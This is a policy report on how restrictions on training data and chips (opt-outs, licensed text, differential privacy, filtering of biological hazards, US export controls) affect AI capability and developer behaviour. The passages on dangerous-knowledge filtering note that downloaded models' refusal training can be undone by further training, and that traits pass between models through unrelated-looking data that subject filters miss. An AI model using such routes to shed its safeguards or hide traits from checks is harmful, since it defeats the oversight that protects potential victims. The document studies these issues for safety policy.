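Because other sites republish the same text, models lose little capability when developers honor opt-outs, but the opt-outs also protect owners less. After the New York Times website was removed from the training data, the share of documents containing a 50-word passage from it fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, so about three quarters of these documents remained. When prompted with the start of a New York Times article, the compliant model's longest word-for-word match with the original was on average only 8% shorter than the other model's.

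### Text with an open licence

An opt-out rule allows training on any text whose owner has not objected. A stricter rule would allow only text that is out of copyright or that its owner has licensed for anyone to use. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books and computer code. They left out collections whose licence labels they did not trust, since people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant.

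"The Common Pile" compares its text with other training data by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each collection. It uses "Comma", a filtered version of its text, for training.

| Training data | What it contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Carefully filtered web text, mostly unlicensed | 43.7% |
| OSCAR | Lightly filtered web text, mostly unlicensed | 40.9% |
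| Comma | Openly licensed text from 30 sources | 40.8% |
| The Pile | An older mixture that includes unlicensed text | 39.6% |
| Common Corpus | Openly licensed text in many languages | 37.6% |
| KL3M | Mostly government documents | 36.2% |

Restricting training to openly licensed text lowered overall scores by about three percentage points compared with the best web data. Nearly all of the loss was in everyday common sense. Comma did slightly better than FineWeb on a broad test of academic knowledge, but scored 39.9% against 48.2% on a test of choosing the most plausible way to continue a description. Openly licensed text includes plenty of science but few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

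Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, each with 7 billion parameters. The first was trained on one trillion tokens and averaged 54.7%, slightly above five models of the same size and training length that had used unlicensed text. The second was trained on two trillion tokens and averaged 57.4%, compared with 55.8% for Meta's Llama 2 and 58.8% for a DeepSeek model. These comparisons somewhat favor the licensed data, because the other models dated from 2023 and early 2024, when developers had less experience filtering text. Qwen3 8B, a leading small model when the Common Pile came out, averaged 71.3%.

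Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, far more than the Common Pile could supply. After filtering, the collection held about 460 billion tokens, so training the two-trillion-token model required repeating some sources up to 16 times. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model learns almost as much from up to four passes over the same text as from new text, but gains less and less after that. By this rule of thumb, the Common Pile is equivalent to about 1.8 trillion tokens of new text, a twentieth of what Qwen3 used. The supply is growing, though, and about half of the collection has been created since 2020.

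Openly licensed text is much scarcer in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest such collection in German, with about 155 billion tokens. Over 80% of it is news or cultural material, mostly from historical newspapers and old books, and only 0.5% is scientific. A model trained on this text alone would learn from a lot of nineteenth-century prose but have very little material on modern medicine.

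How much capability a model loses also depends on which licences its developers accept as permission to train. Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange use "share-alike" licences, under which anyone who adapts the text must release the result on the same terms. The Common Pile includes such text, but the Dutch project described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) leaves it out, in case a trained model legally counts as an adaptation. Applying the Dutch rule to the first Comma model would have removed at least 22% of its training tokens.

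### Apertus and its successor

The best test of an opt-out rule on a large model comes from *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). Swiss public institutions trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The developers applied opt-outs from January 2025 to web pages collected as far back as 2013, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. They also removed some personal details and the most toxic pages.

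Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models on a similar number of tokens without such a rule. The table compares average scores before either developer trained its models to follow instructions, with a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for reference.

| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 53.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 58.9% |
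| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8% | 72.5% |

The smaller Apertus model matched or beat its Llama counterpart, but the larger one was almost 8 points behind on factual knowledge. This could mean that large models lose more from opt-outs, because they can store more of the facts in the missing text. But the models differ in many other ways. For example, about 40% of Apertus's training text was not in English, which left less room for the English text that many of these tests draw on.

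A training mistake may also explain some of the large model's disappointing scores. When Xu, Turki and colleagues (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026) continued training the 70B model, they got better results by doubling its learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. They concluded that the original rate had probably been too low.

Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, follows the same opt-out rule but uses better text and much more maths and code. The 8B model's average in reasoning, maths and coding rose from 34.0% to 53.1%, above Llama 3.1 8B's 45.5%. Much of the original model's weakness in these subjects therefore came from choices unrelated to opt-outs.

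The successor is still far behind the best current open-weight models. Apertus 1.5 70B averages 58.3% on the same kinds of task, while Qwen3.5 27B, less than half its size, averages 82.8%. The data rule may account for some of this gap, but outsiders cannot tell how much because Alibaba does not publish Qwen's training data and the two developers had different budgets.

Apertus also includes a protection for owners that does not require removing their text. The developers skip a random selection of tokens during training, so the model never learns to predict a whole passage word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this largely prevented the models from reciting text, even text that appeared 128 times in the training data. Owners who object only to copying might accept this, but it would not satisfy those who object to any use of their work.

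### Training with a privacy guarantee

Removing names and email addresses from training data misses many private details. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one example can influence the finished model. At each training step, the developer calculates how each example would change the weights, caps the size of that change, averages the changes over a large batch and adds random noise. The noise hides whether any particular example was in the batch.

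A number called epsilon (ε) measures the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values mean more privacy. Adding or removing one training example can make any given training result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance called delta. When ε is 2, the limit is about 7.4 times as likely.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with one billion parameters, trained using this method with an ε of at most 2. This table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without the guarantee, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

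| Test | VaultGemma 1B (private) | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Plausible continuations | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The private model lost 20 to 29 points on these tests, although Gemma 3's newer design accounts for some of the difference. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. But when they tested about a million samples of the training text, they could not get the private model to reproduce any of them, even approximately. They detected some memorisation in every earlier Gemma model.

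The guarantee applies to each 1,024-token passage rather than to each person. If someone's address appears on many web pages, the model can still learn it, because learning it doesn't depend on any single passage.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Consent rules for training data do little to remove dangerous knowledge. Apertus 1.5's developers tested it on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, a rough measure of knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks. The 8B model answered 53.2% correctly, compared with 54.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 25% expected from guessing. Reducing this knowledge requires filtering out dangerous material, even when its owner has consented to its use.

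In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text that could help someone misuse biology. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small AI model to select which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did little better than guessing on the dangerous biology questions, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who can download the weights can undo this with a little more training. The filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as models protected by existing methods could. That is only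 about 0.05% of the original training, so a group with more text and computing power might overcome this resistance.

Anthropic's results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen and colleagues used an AI classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a third of its accuracy above chance. General ability did not clearly suffer. Because the original score was low, the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise have expert knowledge.

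Filtering dangerous information out of training data keeps a model from memorising it, but the model can still understand that information when it reads it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. A model that can search the web may also find it there. Filtering therefore protects best when a model works offline or when the information is hard to find. Developers of models with search tools also need to control what those tools return.

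### Leaving viruses out of a biological model

Some AI models are trained on DNA instead of text. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on genomes from across the tree of life and can predict the effects of mutations or generate new sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data because they feared someone might use the model to design a dangerous virus.

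As intended, Evo 2 performed poorly on those viruses, and its predictions about mutations in the proteins of human viruses were close to random. It still worked well on bacteria, human genes and viruses that infect bacteria, all of which its developers had kept in the training data. But excluding the other viruses also kept scientists from using the model to study vaccines for human viruses, because that research depends on the same data as the dangerous applications.

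The omission was also less durable than the text filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Black and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on genomes from human viruses and partly restored the missing ability, although its predictions were still weak. The genomes are in public databases, so others can still obtain them when a developer leaves them out of a model's training data.

This has led researchers including Jaspreet Pannu of Johns Hopkins University to propose restricting the data itself. Their "biosecurity data levels", proposed in *Science* in February 2026, are modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open. Controls would apply to a small amount of new data that could teach a model what makes a virus more dangerous, such as measurements linking mutations to how easily the virus spreads. Approved scientists could still work with these data in secure computing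 systems.

Such controls would work better for unpublished data than for genomes already copied around the world. They would also have to cover the main countries that produce the data, or developers could get equivalent measurements elsewhere.

### Can synthetic data replace what is missing?

Developers may be able to replace restricted text with synthetic data, but this can defeat the purpose of the restriction. If a newspaper refuses to let AI companies use its articles, a developer can train on another model's summaries of them and still benefit from the reporting.

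Kandpal and colleagues left out text written by AI models because the law has not settled whether a developer can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. Apertus's developers were less strict. They trained the first version to follow instructions partly on synthetic examples, and used a Qwen model to score its answers on controversial subjects. For version 1.5, they added collections containing text that other models had written or translated. The improvement in version 1.5 therefore does not show what a developer could achieve without help from less restricted models.

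Keeping such text out is also hard. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose developers barred leading commercial models from writing its training answers. An audit of an earlier version found 37 lines that Anthropic's Claude had rewritten, including some answers. It also found a Tamil dataset labelled with a licence that permits commercial use, although the English original's licence does not.

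Synthetic data poses less privacy risk if it comes from a model trained with differential privacy. The guarantee covers anything produced from that model, so it extends to a second model trained only on its output. Developers can also filter synthetic text for dangerous content, as they would human writing. However, Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers, when both started from the same base model. A filter that checks only for dangerous subjects would miss this.

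### Larger models and stricter rules

Tests on small models may understate how much capability a restriction removes, because a small model can't lose knowledge it would never have gained. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on New York Times articles. Their unrestricted model answered 28.9% correctly and their compliant model 27.5%, while guessing would give 25%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 89.8% without seeing the articles. A large model has far more of this knowledge to lose, although it may also be better at learning the same facts from other sources or working out the answer from the question.

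One study suggests that missing training data has a greater effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

That is encouraging for safety because it suggests that filtering could remove dangerous knowledge from large models too. It is less encouraging for consent because the same effect could widen the medical gap that Fan and colleagues found. But Rathi and Radford tried to remove all medical content, whereas opt-outs leave many medical sites in place.

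The loss in capability could also grow quickly if more owners withhold their data or the rules get stricter. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) estimated that robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, but that websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45%. The result of the news experiment can't be extended to a change this large, because it depended on other sites being free to repeat the news.

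How a rule treats owners who have stated no preference can matter even more. For one collection of images and text, Xu and colleagues found that excluding sites known to have opted out would remove about 2% of the images, while keeping only images from sites in their database of robots.txt files would remove about 96%. A law that required developers to check permission before using anything could therefore exclude far more data than one that let owners object.

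### Which restrictions are cheap?

| Restriction | Measured cost | Who or what it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out sites that opt out | No clear general loss in small models, and about 2 points on medical tests | Owners who object, though copies of their work remain |
| Use only openly licensed text | About 3 points in small models, and too little text for a leading model | Owners who have not given permission |
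| Train with differential privacy | About 20 to 30 points on several tests | People and passages in the training data |
| Remove text about dangerous biology | No clear loss in unrelated subjects | Potential victims of misuse |
| Remove genomes of human and animal viruses | Poor performance on those viruses, including for medical research | Potential victims of misuse, until someone adds the data back |

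Of the restrictions on training data, opt-outs and hazardous-text filtering reduce capability the least. Opt-outs make the source of the data more acceptable, while filtering reduces harm from the model's use, so a government that wants both benefits would need both rules. Evidence suggests that a developer could follow both without losing much general ability, though no published experiment has tested this at the size of today's leading models.

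But a restriction that barely reduces capability may not redirect much research. Developers can respect today's opt-outs by deleting 8% of their English text and training as before, much as spray-can makers complied with the 1978 CFC ban by switching to pumps that already existed. A requirement for private training would give developers a much stronger reason to look for new methods, because current private training methods would put them years behind.

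## How have AI developers responded to limits on data and chips?

AI developers have mostly responded to limits on data by paying for data, leaving some of it out or launching products later, and have rarely changed how they build models. US controls on chip exports affected research more, pushing Chinese developers towards Chinese chips and methods that need less computing power. Neither change makes AI safer in itself.

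| Response | Copyright law | EU data protection law | US chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection | Few signs of new training methods | Some shift in patents towards methods that need less data | More efficient methods and Chinese-made chips |
| Relocation | Training outside the reach of British law, probably for other reasons | Little evidence | Training in overseas data centres |
| Delay | Little evidence | AI assistants launched weeks or months late | Slower releases of some Chinese models |
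| Continuation | The same training on bought or licensed copies | The same products, with ways to object | Use of stockpiled, weakened and smuggled chips |

### Pirated books and bought books

US copyright law lets people copy a work without permission if the copying is "fair use", which depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for copying their books. The *Order on Fair Use* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, and bought print books, tore off the bindings and scanned the pages.

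In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic made fair use of the books when it trained on them and when it scanned the copies it had bought, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright*. He did not excuse the pirated copies. Anthropic had kept those as a permanent library even after deciding never to train on them again, according to a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025).

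Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) notes that $3,000 is four times the usual minimum award of $750. The maximum was $150,000 a work, or about $72 billion in total, so Anthropic had a strong reason to avoid a trial. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed against the settlement.

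The settlement covers only past copying. Authors can still sue over the models' output and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but did not have to retrain or withdraw any model.

The permitted option, buying books, was also cheap. The programmer Willison quotes Alsup's finding that Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of print books, often second-hand. That is between a few dollars and tens of dollars a book, compared with $3,000 for each pirated work in the settlement. A company that obeys the ruling can therefore continue the same research, training the same kind of model on the same text from a different supplier. Anthropic had started buying books about a year before the ruling, possibly in part because it feared a lawsuit.

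The result is mixed for authors. The limit on piracy made the source of the books lawful, but authors earn nothing when someone buys a used copy of their book, and the ruling lets the buyer train on it without their consent.

### Why US law is still unsettled

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the authors suing the company had offered too little evidence that its models hurt their sales. But he thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both judges confined their rulings to the facts before them.

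A third case went against the developer. The start-up Ross Intelligence asked to license material from Thomson Reuters' database Westlaw to build an AI search engine for legal research. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross would be a competitor. Ross then trained its system on memos that another company had written from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In September 2026, in the first US appeals decision on AI training, an appeals court upheld a ruling that this was not fair use, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

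Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for treating the headnotes as copyrightable. The decision may not apply to chatbots. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that Ross's system found existing court opinions and did not write new text, and that the judges stressed theirs was not a generative AI case.

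Ross abandoned its platform in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the appeals court decided what the law required. Anthropic, by contrast, announced $13 billion of new investment in the same week as its $1.5 billion settlement. An unclear limit can shut down a small developer even if a large one can pay the legal costs and continue.

The largest case is still open before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. It combines a dozen or so lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including one from the New York Times. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. The publishers say the case involves 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At Anthropic's price of $3,000 per book, these works would cost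 about $32 billion, although a news article is worth much less than a book.

### Did licensing change the technique or only the price?

Developers have signed many data licences while waiting for the courts to rule. According to press reports, Google agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which a technology company would pay $5,000 a book, split between author and publisher, for three years' use.

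Ordinary text is cheaper. In 2024 Reuters reported a market rate of about a tenth of a cent per word, or $100 for a 100,000-word book. But at that rate, a training set the size of Apertus's (15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion English words) would cost about $11 billion. Developers therefore license selected collections and take most of the rest from the open web.

Licensed text normally goes through the same training as any other text, so most deals changed only the price. Three changes go a little further:

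- Developers filter outputs to stop models from reproducing long passages. Anthropic already did so with its chatbot, and the authors in its case did not claim that it had given users copies of their books.
- Some news licences let a chatbot look up an article when a user asks a question, then quote it and link to it. The model doesn't have to memorise the article. But developers also want this for accuracy, since a model can't otherwise know today's news.
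- After settling with Universal Music in October 2025, the AI music company Udio stopped users from downloading the songs they made and planned a new service trained on licensed music.

Udio made the most extensive changes, but they mainly affect where people can use the songs. A licensed music generator can still work the same way as an unlicensed one.

A product built on licensed data may also depend indirectly on the data that limits restrict. Adobe advertised its Firefly image generator as trained on licensed and out-of-copyright pictures. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the training images were AI-generated, including some from Midjourney, which had trained its model on pictures from across the web.

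If OpenAI wins in New York, licences will lose their value as protection against lawsuits. Developers might still pay for text behind paywalls, fast access to new articles and writing they commission from experts. They would have bought much of this material even without the threat of lawsuits, so copyright law explains only part of their spending on data.

### How the place of training can decide a case

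Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI for training the image generator Stable Diffusion on Getty's pictures. British copyright law applies to copying in Britain, and Stability said it had trained the model on Amazon's servers in the US. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that any of the training had taken place in Britain.

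Getty then argued instead that the finished model was itself an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument because the model's weights did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over early versions that sometimes reproduced its watermark. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an illegal copy.

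A Munich court took a different view that month, finding that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that the memorised lyrics counted as copies. Where courts accept that reasoning, a developer can't avoid a claim just by training abroad.

Countries differ widely in what they let commercial developers copy for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large collections:

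| Place | Rule for commercial training |
|---|---|
| Japan | Allowed for data analysis, unless it unreasonably harms the owner |
| Singapore | Allowed if the developer has lawful access, and contracts cannot forbid it |
| European Union | Allowed unless the owner opts out |
| United Kingdom | The exception covers only non-commercial research |
| United States | Courts decide each case under fair use |
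| Australia | No exception, and the government ruled one out in October 2025 |

These differences give developers a reason to move their training, but it is hard to find one that has moved because of them. If copyright law decided where companies train, Japan and Singapore should have attracted far more training than they have. Companies instead train mostly in the US, which has the most chips and large cloud providers, even though its copyright law is less certain. Stability would probably have used American servers regardless of British law.

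There is better evidence that consent rules affect how much data mining researchers do. Christian Handke and colleagues compared academic publications across countries and found that data mining made up a smaller share of research where scientists needed the owner's permission to do it. These countries also differ in many other ways, so the law may not explain all of the gap.

The EU's AI Act is meant to remove the advantage of training abroad. Companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe must have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and the law's preamble says this should apply no matter where they trained the model. The preamble is not binding on its own, so courts may have to decide how far the duty extends.

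### Privacy law and the direction of research

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and to collect only what they need for a stated purpose. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. The law protects people in the EU even if the company is elsewhere, so companies gain less by moving.

Several studies found that companies used less data or produced less. Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European firms with similar American ones, using records from a large cloud computing provider. They estimated, using difference-in-differences, that the GDPR reduced the data European firms stored by 26% and their computing by 15%. The regulation had much the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

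They also found that data and computing were strong complements. Firms with less data also did less computing, rather than analysing the data they had more intensively. This suggests that a limit on data may not produce cleverer methods, though most of these firms were using software, not doing AI research.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that about a third of apps left the store because of the GDPR and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been intrusive or little used. But the success of new apps is difficult to predict, so the researchers expected the fall in new apps to cause users to miss out on some good ones.

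The number of apps does not show the direction of research. Knut Blind and colleagues found no clear fall in overall innovation among German firms, but they did find a shift from radically new products towards smaller improvements. Supporters of the law wanted a different change of direction.

Patents give the most relevant evidence. Pia Andres, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente separated AI patents for methods that need a lot of data from those for methods that need little. They found that the GDPR shifted some European patenting towards methods that need little data, as the theory of directed technical change predicts. They also found that it reduced AI patenting overall and strengthened the position of established companies.

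A method that needs less data is not always more private. A model could learn from a few hundred medical records and still reveal a patient's illness. Patents also cover only part of AI research, since developers publish some methods without patenting them and keep others secret.

The best-known privacy methods did not begin as responses to the GDPR. Researchers in the US proposed differential privacy in 2006. In early 2016, Google researchers described federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. The EU had been debating the GDPR but had not yet adopted it. The law may have increased the use of these methods, much as the EU's cosmetics law encouraged companies to adopt skin tests that already existed.

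### AI products that arrived late in Europe

Regulators have delayed several chatbots by questioning how companies handled personal data:

| Product | What happened | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI withdrew it after an order in March 2023 and restored it in late April | About 4 weeks |
| Google's Bard | Opened in 180 countries in May 2023, but in the EU only in July | About 2 months |
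| Meta AI | Meta postponed its European launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | About 9 months |

Meta launched its assistant in the US in September 2023, a year and a half before launching it in the EU. Only the last nine months of that gap clearly followed from the privacy regulators' objections. Some other delays had different causes. Apple blamed EU competition law when it held back its AI features there in 2024.

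The companies returned with much the same technology. OpenAI gave Italians more information, a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and an age check. Meta first launched a model it had not trained on European users' posts. In May 2025, after offering those users a way to object, it began training on their public posts, and a German court refused to stop it.

In these cases, developers delayed their plans and then went ahead. Users gained some protection, since they can object and keep their posts out of the training data. But an objection form on a website requires no research, and Meta didn't need a new training method to comply.

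### A restriction on chips

US export controls are the clearest test so far of a binding restriction on an input to AI, although they are not ethical limits. The government imposed them to slow China's military and technological progress, so it wants the delay that supporters of ethical limits would rather avoid.

In October 2022 the US banned companies from selling China chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, responded with the H800. It was about as fast as the banned H100 at AI calculations, but the links between chips in the same server ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. A year later the government banned the H800 too.

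DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, using 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s, eleven times as many. It did worse than V3 on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. At $2 per chip-hour, V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, salaries and the price of the chips.

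### How DeepSeek saved computing power

DeepSeek's papers from 2024 and 2025 describe several ways to get more from each chip:

- **A mixture of experts** divides much of the network into small parts called experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but a router sends each token to only 8 of 256 experts in a layer, plus one that handles every token. The model therefore uses 37 billion parameters per token, or about 6% of the total.
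- **Compressed memory.** While a model writes, it stores information about every earlier token so that it can refer back to them. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores a short summary instead. It needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a 100,000-token document, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52.
- **Shorter numbers.** V3 did many of its calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which are more precise but take up twice the space. To limit rounding errors, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision.
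- **Simpler reinforcement learning.** The usual method trains a second network to predict how good an answer will be. DeepSeek instead had the model answer the same question several times and rewarded answers that scored above the group's average. It used this for its R1 reasoning model in January 2025.
- **Sparse attention**, which DeepSeek released in September 2025, uses a quick search to pick the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens and ignores the rest in the main calculation. In a 128,000-token document, that is one token in about 62. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half at the same time.

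The H800's slow links required other changes. Developers often split each layer of a network across all the chips in a server, which then have to exchange results constantly. DeepSeek avoided this when it trained V3. It also sent each token to experts on no more than four servers. On each chip, it reserved 20 of the 132 processing units for moving data, so that the chip could calculate and communicate at the same time.

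### How much credit the controls deserve

The workarounds for slow links between chips are fairly clear cases of redirection. In a 2025 paper on V3's hardware, DeepSeek's engineers explained that they avoided splitting layers across chips because of the H800's limited bandwidth, which Nvidia had cut to comply with US rules. With H100s, they would have had less reason to develop these workarounds.

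The controls had less influence on the other methods. Google researchers used a mixture of experts in language models in 2017, and the French company Mistral released a popular mixture-of-experts model in 2023. The H800 had as much memory as the H100, so the ban did not create the need for compressed memory. Every developer that pays for chips wants to use fewer of them. Meta was free to buy H100s, but it also adopted a mixture of experts for Llama 4 in 2025.

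Scarcity probably still made efficiency more urgent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But DeepSeek had acquired some 10,000 older Nvidia chips before the controls began, so it always had some good hardware.

Training was becoming more efficient before the controls took effect. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. Over the five months between Llama 3.1 and V3, that trend would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 1.5, far less than the elevenfold difference. But Meta had chosen a simple, stable design for Llama 3.1, so the comparison makes DeepSeek's advance look larger than it was. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who supports the controls, argued in January 2025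 that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the trend.

The effect of chip controls would be hard to measure with a difference-in-differences study. American companies can copy the methods DeepSeek publishes, so the controls also affect the comparison group.

### Chinese chips

The controls also gave Chinese chip makers a larger market. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from the AI platform Hugging Face, reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that domestic demand is so strong that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has shelved plans to sell its chips abroad.

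China would have pursued its own chips even without US export controls. Its government set targets for domestic semiconductors in 2015, and Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026) describes a Chinese policy that covers everything from chips to applications. Chinese officials have also discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the US still allowed. The export controls probably sped up a shift to domestic chips that China had already begun.

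Training on Chinese chips has been difficult. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to unstable, poorly documented software and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, then gone back to Nvidia's. Meituan, a food delivery company, has since claimed to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible and whether DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Huawei chips.

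Supply is a bigger problem. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about processors in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, and expects Chinese factories to make enough for a large domestic market. But each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which the US restricts too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Epoch expects that slower processors will also be holding Huawei back by then.

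Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one large site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much heat these could rem, and estimated how much power the computers could use. They combined this with Huawei's chip sales and concluded that the site's working buildings hold about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s.

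That is about 7% of the computing power at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The Chinese figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the highest would be about an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, argue that the controls help Huawei catch up by protecting it from competition. Their argument fits the theory of directed technical change, in which a larger market attracts more research. Supporters reply that Nvidia's chips would help China more than the lost market would hurt it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The chip shortage favours the supporters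 for now, because competition from Nvidia would take few sales from Huawei if it can already sell every chip it makes. That could change once Huawei can produce more.

### Training in other countries

Chinese companies also used restricted chips outside China. Export controls generally did not stop foreign data centres from renting the chips to Chinese customers. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers. That November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asia.

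This is the clearest case of relocation under any of the three limits. The researchers could stay in China while moving their data and calculations abroad. Stem cell researchers usually had to find a foreign partner with a laboratory to relocate their work, but an AI developer needs only a contract and a way to transfer the data.

Other companies broke the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude for this purpose.

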